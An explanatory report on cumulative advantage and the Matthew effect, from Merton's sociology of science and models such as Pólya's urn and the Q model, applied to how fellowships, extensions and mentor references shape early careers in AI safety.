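# Cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect in early AI safety careers

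## What are the Matthew effect and cumulative advantage?

Cumulative advantage is a process in which one success raises the chance or size of later successes, so people who start with similar ability can end up with very different levels of success. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the closely related term "Matthew effect" in 1968 for the extra credit that well-known scientists get for work comparable to that of unknown ones. Many writers now use it more loosely for any case in which early success causes later success. Both ideas grew out of research on academic science. They are relevant to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, because newcomers often enter it through fellowships. These are selective programmes, usually about three months long, in which participants do research under a mentor.

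Suppose two equally able people, Ana and Ben, apply to the same fellowship. The committee has thirty places and ranks Ana thirtieth and Ben thirty-first. Five years later, Ana leads a research team and Ben has left the field. Chance could explain some of the difference, since people fall ill or get better offers elsewhere. But the committee's decision may also have contributed to it, through what Ana gained from the fellowship, what other people thought of her for having held it, or what Ben did after he was rejected.

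### Who gets the credit

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton called Ben's position the 41st chair. The French Academy decided early on to have only forty members, and Descartes, Molière and Rousseau were never among them. Merton allowed that judges sometimes choose badly, but he attributed most such exclusions to the fixed number of places. In a generation rich in talent, some of the people outside will be as good as some of those inside, however carefully the judges choose.

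His main argument was about what happens after some people have the honour and others don't. He drew on long interviews with Nobel laureates by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman in the early 1960s. (He later conceded that he had used so much of her material that the paper should have carried both their names.) The laureates repeatedly complained that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. A physicist told her, "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit."

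Merton saw the pattern mainly in two situations. When a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, readers remember the famous name. One laureate in medicine often left his name off joint papers for that reason. When two scientists independently make the same discovery, the better-known one usually gets most of the recognition.

Twenty years later, Merton explained in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that these two situations matter because they hold quality nearly constant. Coauthors share a single paper, and independent discoverers have found much the same thing, so better work can explain little of the extra credit that famous scientists receive. The rest looks like a status effect, a change in how people judge work or a person that is caused only by the person's standing, with quality held fixed.

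He took one example from the geneticists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, who published their joint work as two back-to-back papers and swapped the order of their names. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's name first about 310 times. Lewontin was already well known to population geneticists and Hubby was not, and the two men attributed the difference to the Matthew effect. But the papers also differed in content. Hubby's described a method, while Lewontin's applied it to natural populations, and population geneticists may have found the application more useful.

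Merton trusted the interviews because the laureates were describing an injustice that benefited them. That is a decent reason to believe the effect exists, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

When one physicist was young, it irritated him to see famous men get credit for things he had also worked out. Later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton called this a rough sort of justice, since the two errors cancel over a lifetime, but he added in a note that they can cancel only for those who eventually become famous. If Ben leaves the field, he will never get the extra credit that would make up for the credit he missed early on.

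### Why the effect might help science

Merton thought the effect was partly unjust but also helped scientists choose what to read. Even in the 1960s, scientists read very little of what their journals printed. One study that he cited found that any one chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, 1 percent of psychologists or fewer read about half of the research reports in the core journals in the months after they appeared. The author's name is a quick way to choose, and between 15 and 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read were based on it.

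A famous name can quickly draw attention to an important result. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would get too little credit. Merton also thought the name was informative, because eminent scientists had often learnt to pick important problems and leave weak papers unpublished. Readers who expect a paper to matter study it more closely and get more out of it, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling.

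He acknowledged that his supporting evidence was thin. Stephen and Jonathan Cole had asked more than 1,300 American physicists which other physicists' work they knew. Nobel laureates scored 85 on this measure of visibility, and physicists without any award scored 17. But the survey covered each physicist's whole body of work, and laureates presumably had better work to be known for.

Merton thought the Matthew effect was harmful when people judged work by its author's name instead of reading it. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript by Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, then found merit in it after learning he wrote it. Merton wrote that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees did this.

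### From credit to opportunity

Near the end of the 1968 paper, Merton turned from credit to the distribution of resources and students, and introduced cumulative advantage. Centres with a record of excellence receive far more resources, and their prestige attracts a disproportionate share of promising students. Six American universities had trained 22 percent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of those who went on to win Nobel prizes. Cumulative advantage could explain this gap, but so could those universities merely being good at admitting future laureates.

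Merton's 1988 paper focuses on cumulative advantage. Early advantages in training, position or resources bring further advantages, so the gap between scientists widens until something counteracts it. Merton states explicitly that this process can start whether the first success comes from ability or chance.

Merton worried most about people who start slowly. Schools and universities compare people of the same age and reward those who are ahead, but early speed may be a poor guide to where someone ends up. Students whom teachers treat as ordinary may also come to believe they are. Of 120 university physicists the Coles studied, thirty published little at first, and five of those thirty later became highly productive. Merton remarked that whether to call this "only" five or "as many as" five is a matter of judgement. The count also doesn't show how many of the other twenty-five would have become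 productive with better support. Family money matters too, he argued, because it lets some slow starters stay in the system long enough for somebody to notice them. *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (2023) applies the same reasoning to careers in computing, describing time away from the job market, for instance because of motherhood, as the possible start of a cumulative disadvantage.

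Something must limit cumulative advantage, since otherwise a few rich universities would by now employ nearly every great scientist. Merton suggested some possible limits: talented juniors may dislike being overshadowed by their mentors, a poorer university can put its money into one excellent department, and governments sometimes spread funds around on purpose. He called these suggestions speculation because nobody had systematically studied such forces in science.

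The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a model of citations in 1976. *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014) explains that Price was describing "the situation in which success breeds success". In his model, the chance that a new paper cites an older one is proportional to the citations the older one already has. Under that rule alone, an uncited paper would never be cited, so one remedy is to count publication as a first citation. A paper with nine citations is then ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with none. A few papers end up with very many citations while most get hardly any, much as in real citation data, even though the model does not include differences in quality.

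Quality may still play a part in real citations, as *Science of science* (2022) explains. Suppose that every paper attracts citations at its own steady rate, and that a few papers have much higher rates than the rest. The counts would be just as lopsided without any feedback. These steady differences would also produce a correlation between past and new citations, which researchers often take as proof of cumulative advantage. The same problem arises with careers. If someone with three grants wins a fourth, the first three may have helped, or the person may have been a strong applicant all along.

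### Growth that feeds on itself, and a fixed gap

Sociologists have used the term "cumulative advantage" for several different things, which Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich distinguished in a 2006 review. The most important distinction for this report is between growth that depends on what a person already has and a persistent gap between groups.

*What Is the Matthew Effect?*, the opening chapter of a book by the sociologist Daniel Rigney, gives the example of two people who deposit $1,000 and $100 in the bank at 10 percent interest. After ten years they have $2,594 and $259. The ratio is still ten to one, but the gap has grown from $900 to $2,335. This is cumulative advantage in the strict sense, because each year's gain depends on the balance.

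Now suppose there is no interest, and one person receives $100 every year and the other $50, purely because of their families. The gap still widens, by $50 a year, but how much money each person already has doesn't affect how much they receive. If the poorer person gets an extra $100 at the start, it grows to $259 after ten years with interest, but stays at $100 under the fixed allowances.

*Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* similarly separates the possibilities, listing higher returns on larger initial resources, long exposure to a good or bad condition, and one status leading to the next, as when education leads to a better job. The distinction affects how much one fellowship place could help Ben. If his trouble is a fixed gap, say because employers always prefer graduates of certain universities, the place would do him limited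 good, but if each opening makes the next more likely, it could still be shaping his career years later.

Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, use a test from DiPrete and Eirich, which requires that the process be able to magnify small differences over time and make it hard for whoever is behind to catch up. They also point out that a person's own rise is different from a widening gap between people. For example, Ana and Ben may both be gaining, but Ben may be gaining faster.

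### Four routes from one success to the next

Early advantage most obviously leads to later advantage through resources. A fellowship can bring money, computing power, and months free from other work. Merton listed similar resources for scientists (equipment, able assistants, and time for research), along with colleagues at the frontier of their field and early news of others' findings. With these resources, Ana can finish a project that Ben could only have outlined in his evenings.

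Ana may also learn more. Merton's laureates said that working under great scientists had taught them which problems were worth attacking, which they valued more than technique. More recently, Roksa, Peugh and colleagues followed the research skills of graduate students over an academic year. The students who began ahead pulled further ahead, and they more often reported that their advisors demanded independence. One possible explanation is that advisors give stronger students more demanding work, which makes them stronger still, though the students who began ahead may also have been quicker learners.

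The fellowship also gives Ana status, so an employer who sees it on her CV may rate her above Ben even if the three months taught her nothing. This is partly a reasonable guess, since a selective committee picked her, but in this case the committee had no real information that separated the two. According to research cited in *Individual and gender inequality in computer science*, an author's reputation drives the Matthew effect mainly while a publication has few citations, and after that the publication's own visibility becomes the main driver. If that holds more widely, newcomers are especially exposed to status effects, because they have little work to be judged on.

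The last route is through the applicant's own decision whether to keep applying. A refusal can persuade Ben that he isn't good enough, or he may run out of savings. Ana then stays ahead of him even if nobody favours her in later competitions, because he has stopped applying. Zuckerman and Merton proposed a similar process among older scientists, in which those whom the reward system recognises as productive tend to stay in research, while those whose output is falling move into other jobs.

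Only the status route is unearned in a plain sense. If Ana learns more, she is the better researcher by the time an employer compares her with Ben, and hiring her is no mistake. If she has more resources, the work she produces with them is still real. Ben's rejection may still have been bad luck, and one can object to how the first place was awarded, but the later judges are responding to a real difference, which they would not be under a pure status effect. The share of later success that comes from early access can therefore be quite different from the share that is undeserved.

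### Separating the effect of an award from the choice of winners

The example assumes that Ana and Ben are equally able, but real winners and losers usually differ before the award, because the committee's job is to pick the stronger applicants. Such a preexisting difference is called a selection effect. To know what a fellowship did for Ana, researchers would need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to her without it. Nobody can observe that, so they look for a similar person who didn't get the fellowship and compare the two.

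A hypothetical fellowship scores 300 applicants on a 100-point scale and admits the 100 who score 70 or more. Five years later, 60 of those admitted (60 percent) work in the field, compared with 40 of the 200 rejected (20 percent). It would be careless to credit the programme with the whole difference of 40 percentage points.

A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below such a cutoff. Suppose twenty applicants scored 70 or 71 (the narrow winners) and twenty scored 68 or 69 (the near misses). Reviewers can hardly tell a 69 from a 70, so the two groups should be about equally able, and the near misses can show roughly how the narrow winners would have done without the fellowship. If nine of the narrow winners (45 percent) and seven of the near misses (35 percent) now work in the field, the estimated effect of admission is ten points. If the fellowship helped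 everyone as much as it helped applicants near the cutoff, the other thirty points would be due to selection.

The design fails if a reviewer nudges a favourite from 69 to 70, because the two groups are then no longer comparable. It also estimates the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, and the fellowship may do more or less for someone who scored 95. The estimate in this example rests on a difference of two people, which could easily be luck. A convincing study needs many more applicants near the cutoff than a small programme has. Even a precise estimate would combine the effects of all four routes, so the ten points could come from better research, a line on a CV, or applicants who narrowly missed out and never applied again.

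## Can small early differences produce large ones between equally able people?

Small early differences can produce large ones between equally able people in mathematical models, which are simple enough to work through by hand. Measuring how much of the spread in real careers arises this way is harder, because differences in ability can produce exactly the same records.

### Pólya's urn

The best-known model is Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red stands for Ana, blue for Ben, and each draw for an opening that only one of them can have. They start out equal, and the only effect of winning an opening is better odds of winning the next one.

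Ana and Ben are equally likely to win the first draw. If Ana wins it, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so her chance of winning the second draw is two in three. The chance that she wins both is 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three. Ben has the same chance of winning both, which leaves one in three for one win each. After three draws, Ana is equally likely to have won none, one, two or all three. The possible totals remain equally likely as the draws continue, so after 100 draws she is as likely to have won 3 openings as 50 or 97.

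Ana's final share is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the chance that one of the two ends up with at least three quarters of the openings is 50 percent. If winning brought no advantage and every draw were a fair coin toss, each of them would almost certainly have between 45 and 55 percent after 1,000 draws.

The early draws matter most. At the start, one extra red ball raises Ana's chance of winning the next draw from 50 to 67 percent, but once the urn holds 200 balls, half of them red, another red ball raises it only to about 50.2 percent. Whoever wins the first draw has a 75 percent chance of being ahead in the long run. The shares eventually settle, so a late observer sees a steady gap between two people and may well mistake it for a difference in ability. If Ana and Ben had each started with ten balls, representing longer track records, their final shares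 would usually fall between 30 and 70 percent.

### Growth that compounds

Large gaps can also appear without the rivalry in the urn, where every opening that Ana wins is one that Ben loses. Suppose 1,024 equally able researchers each start with one unit of resources and flip a fair coin every year. Heads increases a researcher's resources by 50 percent, and tails leaves them unchanged. After ten years, someone with five heads has 7.6 units, and the one person we would expect to get ten heads has 57.7. If each head had added half a unit instead, these two people would have only 3.5 and 6 units.

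A good year here multiplies the final total by 1.5 whether it comes first or last, so compounding alone produces large gaps without making early luck matter more than later luck.

That changes once bad luck can force people out. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model of firms whose resources rise and fall at random, and which close if those resources fall too low. Firms with bad luck early close. The survivors have usually built up reserves, so their failure rate falls as they age, even though no firm has learnt anything or started out better than the others. In the same way, Ana and Ben could each be due five good years and five bad ones. If Ben's bad years come first and he runs out of savings in the third, he never gets to the good ones.

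### A ladder that gets easier to climb

Petersen, Jung and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative and empirical demonstration of the Matthew effect*, which a journal published in 2011, tested a model of this general kind on real careers. A person starts on the first rung of a ladder and at each step in time either moves up one rung or stays put. The chance of moving up from rung x is

g(x) = 1 − exp[−(x/c)^α]

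where c is roughly the rung at which a newcomer has become a veteran, and α controls how fast the chance rises along the way.

For batters in American baseball, a rung is one turn at bat, and the best fit is c of about 5,000 and α of about 0.77. At these values, a batter on the first rung has about a 0.14 percent chance of advancing at each step and waits about 700 steps for the next turn. The wait falls to about 20 steps by rung 100 and to less than two by rung 5,000. Careers end at random, at the same rate on every rung.

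Most careers in this model end near the bottom of the ladder, while a few last very long. Up to about rung c, the number of careers of length x is proportional to x^(−α) (a power law), and beyond c it falls much faster. If the chance of moving up were the same on every rung, career lengths would follow an exponential curve, and far fewer careers would be very short or very long.

Petersen and colleagues found the predicted shape among more than 20,000 athletes in baseball, basketball and football, and among roughly 400,000 scientific careers in six prominent journals. About 3 percent of American baseball pitchers pitched one inning or less at the top level, and about 3 percent of basketball players played less than 12 minutes. The sports data are more convincing because the scientific data defined a "career" as the time between an author's first and last paper in one journal, so a biologist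 who switched from publishing in *Nature* to *Science* would seem to have stopped publishing.

As with citations, steady differences between people can look like feedback, so the shape alone doesn't show that success breeds success. Petersen and colleagues argued that it does, because they still got an exponential curve when they gave each person a fixed rate of progress and let the rates vary between people. But their calculation assumed that the rates vary fairly little. If slow people greatly outnumber fast ones, so that the number of people with rate λ is proportional to λ^(−α), averaging over everybody gives very nearly the same power law with the same drop-off.

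Petersen and colleagues assumed a narrow spread because athletes' performance in a season mostly clusters around an average. However, these athletes had already made it into a professional league. A slightly better batter may also get far more turns at bat, so opportunities can vary widely even when skill doesn't. And the rising chance of progress in their model combines talent, reputation and productivity, so some of the rise could come from people getting better at their jobs. They say they would need more detailed data to separate these factors.

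### Two worlds with the same records

Made-up numbers make the difficulty easier to see. In World A, 1,000 equally able people apply to a first programme, which picks 200 of them at random. Taking part raises a person's chance of getting into a second programme from 4 to 10 percent. In World B, 200 of the 1,000 applicants are more able than the rest, and the first programme picks exactly those 200. Taking part doesn't change their chance of getting into the second programme, which was already 10 percent, compared with 4 percent for the others.

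| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-round winners among the 200 picked | 20 | 20 |
| Second-round winners among the 800 not picked | 32 | 32 |
| Total if the first programme closes | 40 | 52 |
| Total if the first programme admits everyone | 100 | 52 |

The records contain only the first two rows, and these are identical. A funder would want to know the other two rows, which assume that the second programme has room for everyone who qualifies. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help, since a million applicants would produce the same percentages.

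Following the same people for longer may not help either. Suppose the urn is replaced by a contest in which Ana has a fixed chance of winning each opening, drawn at random from between 0 and 1 before the contest begins. Her chance of winning the first two openings is then one in three, just as it was with the urn. In fact, every possible sequence of wins and losses has the same probability in both contests, a result connected with a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. No record of wins and losses, however long, could therefore distinguish the contest driven entirely by compounding luck from the one driven by a lasting difference between two people.

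Researchers can get around this problem with outside information, for instance by comparing grant applicants on either side of a cutoff or by running randomised experiments on websites. Those who have only career records must make an assumption about how the effects of luck and ability differ over time.

### The Q model

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) assumed that luck varies from paper to paper while a scientist's own characteristics stay the same. Its main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and it measured a paper's impact by the citations received in the first ten years.

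Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last, or any in between, which they called the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career. But the same pattern appeared when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the papers within each career, so it only reflects when physicists publish most.

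This is evidence against one simple form of cumulative advantage. If every success made the next paper more successful, the biggest papers would tend to come late in a career, and papers published after a hit would do better than those before it. Sinatra and colleagues found neither. Success could still help a scientist publish more or stay in science. Physicists with very highly cited papers almost tripled their yearly output over their careers, and those whose first ten papers did well were slightly more likely to remain in academia. The 20-year requirement excluded anyone who left early from the main sample, and early luck may have mattered most for those people.

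The next question was whether scientists differ in anything except luck and the number of papers they write. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper's impact comes out of one common pool. It failed, because some physicists' papers were consistently cited more than others'. So they gave each scientist a fixed multiplier:

impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which everyone draws from the same distribution, and Q is the factor by which the scientist multiplies it. A project with a p of 20 would bring 24 citations to someone with a Q of 1.2 and 200 to someone with a Q of 10. Three physicists in the sample who had each written about 100 papers had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. The estimate of Q uses the average of the logarithms of a person's citation counts, so a single highly cited paper barely changes it. Among 823 physicists with at least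 50 papers, 95 percent had the same Q in both halves of their careers, within the range expected from chance.

In the published figures, luck (p) has a variance of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale and Q has a variance of 0.21, so Q accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in the impact of single papers. Luck partly averages out over many papers, so with 20 papers each, Q would account for about 80 percent of the variation in scientists' averages. An employer who judges a newcomer by the citations of one paper is therefore judging mostly luck, even if the model is right and Q is pure ability.

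### What Q contains

There is little reason to think Q measures only ability. Sinatra and colleagues described it as a scientist's ability to take advantage of available knowledge, but they acknowledged that it might also reflect education or institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. A scientist of ordinary talent who joined a famous department at 22 and stayed for life could have a high and very stable Q. Any advantage that began before the first paper and never wore off would be part of Q. Q also has the defects of the citations it is based on, and *Social Physics* (2026), a recent overview, includes a warning that impact does not equal quality.

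Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, tried to explain scientific success without differences in talent. He simulated 1,000 scientists of equal ability with 25 papers each. The first citations were random. After that, most new citations were copied from earlier ones, and the chance of copying rose with the author's total citations. In more than half of his runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. He put the chance of someone getting three at 0.2 percent if citations were purely random. The spread of citation averages between the simulated scientists also looked much like the spread between real ones.

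Scientists do copy citations. Earlier work on misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggested that they copy about 80 percent of them, and a nonexistent paper, invented as a sample reference in a publisher's template, was cited 400 times. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had misdrawn the curve for their luck-only model. After he corrected it, the Q model still fitted better, but by much less. However, all the papers in his own simulation appear at the same moment, so it cannot explain why the biggest paper falls at random within a career or why Q stays the same for decades. Simkin also thinks that merit has some effect on real citations, since 27 percent of the winners of the Abel Prize, a top award in mathematics, are among the most-cited mathematicians, roughly the top 1 percent.

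Later work has mostly confirmed the Q model's broad picture but has found exceptions. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra found the same structure in film, music and books in *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019). However, *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that a person's best works tend to come close together, which a constant Q cannot explain. The streaks start at random points, so the biggest hit can still come at any time. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that the random-impact rule held in every group examined except academics in the years around their tenure decision. The timing of big papers may depend partly on what an employer rewards.

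The most detailed recent estimate comes from Ibrahim and Zaki's *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), a study of people who publish reusable code packages on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Ibrahim and Zaki counted a project as successful if many other packages came to depend on it. As in science, a person's most successful project came at an almost random point in their career, though slightly more often in the early years.

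Ibrahim and Zaki compared projects at different distances apart in the same person's career to separate a lasting personal factor from momentum, the temporary lift that one success gives to the next. Suppose the correlation in success is 0.30 between neighbouring projects and 0.10 between projects twenty places apart. The remaining 0.10 would count as lasting, and the 0.20 that faded would count as momentum. In their main analysis, the lasting factor made up about a fifth of the persistence in success, and momentum made up the rest. That fifth is probably too low, because most projects had no dependents and so provided little information about who made them. They detected no change in this split after the release of ChatGPT, although the margin of error allows for a moderate shift.

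This method assumes that advantages from luck wear off, but in Pólya's urn they never do. The correlation between any two draws is one third, however far apart they are, so the method would attribute all of the persistence to a lasting personal factor, even though Ana and Ben are identical. Ibrahim and Zaki call their factor "positional advantage", a mixture of skill, visibility and place on the platform, and advise against reading it as ability.

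### Simulating talent and luck

Another approach is to simulate a world with known amounts of talent and luck and see who does well. The most famous attempt, *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018), gave 1,000 simulated people talents between 0 and 1, in a bell curve around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone started with 10 units of capital and worked for 40 years while lucky and unlucky events moved around them at random. An unlucky event always halved a person's capital. A lucky event doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent, so someone with a talent of 0.6 would profit from about six lucky events in ten.

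In one typical run of the simulation, the richest person finished with 2,560 units of capital and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. The top 20 people held 44 percent of all the capital. Over 100 runs, the largest fortune, 40,960 units, again went to someone of average talent. Pluchino and colleagues concluded that the most talented people are almost never the most successful.

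A commenter on the economics website Econlib (2018) objected that this was unsurprising. If you run a random process over a bell curve, most of the people at any given point in the results will come from the middle of the curve, because most people are there. Pluchino and colleagues say much the same in their paper, noting that a talented person has a better chance of great success than an average one, but there are far more average people.

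Their figures support the objection. People with talents above 0.8 came top in only 3 of the 100 runs, but they made up only about 2 percent of the population. The bell curve that Pluchino and colleagues fitted to the winners of 10,000 runs implies that about 7 percent of winners had talents above 0.8, roughly three times their share of the population. The most talented person in each run also ended up with about twice as much capital, on average, as people of average talent.

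The rules also give talent so little effect that luck was bound to decide who became richest. Talent cannot prevent bad luck or bring about good luck. In the typical run, people had an average of 1.35 lucky events in their working lives. At that average, raising a person's talent from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the expected number of doublings from about 0.8 to 1.1, and the richest person needed at least eight.

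Talent matters more in simulations with other rules. *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) describes a simulated game in which players follow better or worse strategies and roll dice. Winners still rolled better than losers, but good strategies made players less dependent on their rolls, and strong players could survive long runs of bad ones. The simulations show that luck can overwhelm talent when success compounds and talent has few chances to affect the result, but they are not evidence that this happens in any actual profession.

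### When the biggest success is a weaker sign of ability

Even when luck matters a great deal, the most successful people are usually the ablest on average. Competition can weaken this link by leaving only people of similar ability. Liu and Tsay describe a study by the organisation theorist James March of school superintendents in Wisconsin, who had all come through several rounds of selection. Their chances of promotion or dismissal hardly varied from person to person, and March called their careers "almost random". Everyone who remained was skilled, so differences in skill could no longer explain much of what happened next.

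The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the link between success and ability can reverse among the most successful people. Their argument assumes that success depends both on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success, and that the strength of this feedback varies more from person to person than ability does.

Of 1,000 hypothetical people, half are able and half less so. Half of each group work where success doesn't lead to more success, and there the able people score 8 and the others 4. The rest work where early luck compounds, so everyone ends up with either 20 or 0. Able people have a 60 percent chance of scoring 20, and the others 40 percent. All 250 people who score 8 are able, but only 150 of the 250 who score 20 are. Ability helps in both settings, but the highest score is a weaker sign of it than the second highest. Denrell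 explains on his website that an extreme result is mainly a sign of rich-get-richer dynamics.

Liu and Tsay give an example from pop music, an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked, on average, only between 40 and 45. The acts whose next singles did best on average had peaked between 22 and 30. The next single's chart position is an imperfect measure of ability because it also depends on promotion and fashion. Liu and Tsay also cite a study in which the highest earners scored lower on cognitive ability, on average, than people who earned somewhat less, though such tests miss much of what makes people good at their jobs.

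The reversal depends on the feedback being much stronger for some people than for others. If it were equally strong for everyone, greater success would normally still indicate greater ability, but less reliably. The dip can also occur below the highest levels of success. When Liu and Tsay surveyed academics about which papers had been most influential, it appeared among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, where papers with more citations got fewer votes. The survey was exploratory, but they reproduced the pattern in a model. In the model, papers in this middle range tend to be mediocre work that got a strong early push, for instance from a famous author or a fashionable topic, while those with slightly fewer citations are more often good work that had bad luck at the start.

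## How does one opening lead to the next in AI safety?

In AI safety, one opening leads to the next because of how programmes and employers choose people, not because of a fixed rule as in Pólya's urn. Less selective programmes help people build the skills and finish the work that more selective ones look for. Employers rely heavily on recommendations from mentors, whom newcomers often meet in a fellowship. But most fellows don't seem to have done an earlier fellowship, so people move from one programme to the next less often than the advice to newcomers suggests. The evidence is much thinner than it is for academic science, and consists mainly of the programmes' own announcements, one set of interviews and one collection of LinkedIn profiles.

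### The usual sequence

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, starts with two short courses from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in AI safety. Each takes five or six days and should be easy to get into. The next step is ARENA, a month of hands-on programming with the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. People who don't get a place can work through the material online.

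After that, the guide recommends remote, unpaid part-time fellowships, which people can combine with a job. The largest is SPAR, with more than 200 participants. The aim is a first strong research result, preferably a paper at a top machine learning conference, and most people will probably need more than one attempt. Full-time, paid fellowships come only after that. They include MATS, a large programme based in Berkeley and London, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the AI company Anthropic runs. Someone who does strong work in one of these is ready to apply for research jobs. The whole move into the field typically takes a year or more.

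A short course contributes to later success mostly through what people learn, though according to the guide, a BlueDot certificate also improves the chance of getting into other programmes, which is a small status effect. ARENA helps almost entirely through learning. A part-time fellowship adds a mentor, whose name and contacts can bring status, and a paper if things go well.

A full-time fellowship contributes to all four routes and can provide generous resources. MATS will pay its fellows $6,400 a month in early 2027, cover their housing and meals, and give those in technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing.

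According to the *Roadmap*, finished work counts for much more than a line on a CV. If selectors judge this way, Ana gains more from the paper she writes during a fellowship than from the fellowship's name.

The formal requirements are looser than this sequence implies. MATS (2026) describes an ideal applicant who knows as much about the field as a BlueDot graduate, but doesn't require the course. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, writes that most of the programmes she lists require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. But these rules only determine who may apply, and the *Roadmap* estimates, from anecdotes, that the median person who gets into a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent.

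### How hard it is to get in

The figures below for SPAR, MATS and Anthropic come from the *Roadmap*. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, published its own figures. The other two come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

| Programme | Intake | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
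| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | About 20%, for people applying to 3–5 projects |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2026 | 14 of 240 applications (5.8%) |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | About 5% |
| Pivotal | Typical rate, as of 2026 | About 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows | Autumn 2025 | 32 of more than 2,000 applications (at most 1.6%) |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | Ended April 2026 | About 1% |

OpenAI is running a pilot Safety Fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, but it doesn't appear to have published how many people applied or were accepted.

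A particular person's chances can differ from these rates. Many weak applications lower the rate without making it harder for a strong applicant to get in. People can also apply to several programmes. If the decisions were independent, five applications with a 5 percent chance each would give a 23 percent chance of at least one place. They aren't independent, because the same gap in a CV counts against the applicant every time.

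*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS has responded by moving to three cohorts a year. Even so, many good applicants will be rejected for lack of places, a position Merton called the 41st chair. If one applicant in ten would do well in a programme that accepts one in twenty, at least half of the suitable applicants miss out.

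### Staying in is easier than getting in

Once someone has a fellowship, their odds of getting further support are much higher. Pivotal accepts about 3 percent of applicants, but about 90 percent of those in its latest cohort who applied for an extension got one, which brings up to six more months of funding, mentorship and workspace. At MATS, more than 80 percent of the fellows who apply for a further 6 to 12 months succeed. A 12-month extension pays about $92,000, compared with less than $20,000 for the original 12 weeks, so a fellow who gets one receives most of their money from the extension, which is easier to get than the original place.

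Extensions aren't automatic. The fellows have already come through a very selective process, and those whose projects went badly may not apply. MATS bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and on a double-blind review of the fellow's project, which should limit status effects because neither side knows the other's name. But Ben, who ranked thirty-first, can't apply for an extension. He has to go back to a competition that accepts 5 percent of applicants, while Ana enters one that accepts 80 percent.

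### Why employers want a reference they trust

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom AI safety organisations want to hire. The strongest signal was direct collaboration, either with the employer or with a trusted colleague who could recommend the candidate. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

The recommendation has to come from someone whose standards the employer knows, which MATS calls a calibrated reference. Ordinary academic references help little because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". References can matter for fellowships too, since MATS checks them for some applicants who pass its first round.

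MATS attributes this reliance on references to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who will need little help, and a bad hire uses up time they can't spare.

Suppose an employer hires someone only if it is at least 80 percent sure they can work with little supervision. Half of all candidates like Ana and Ben can. Ana's mentor has watched her work for three months and gets such judgements right 85 percent of the time. If the mentor says she can work independently, the employer becomes 85 percent sure and hires her. Nobody can vouch for Ben, so the employer stays 50 percent sure and turns him down, even though he started out just as likely as Ana to be good at the job.

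Now suppose senior staff have plenty of time, and the employer needs to be only 40 percent sure. Ben gets the job. Ana also gets it if her mentor recommends her, but not if the mentor gives a bad report, which would leave the employer only 15 percent sure. In this example, a reference is an advantage only when supervision is scarce.

The mentor's reference passes on real information about Ana, so this isn't purely a status effect, but she could get the reference only because she had a place in the fellowship.

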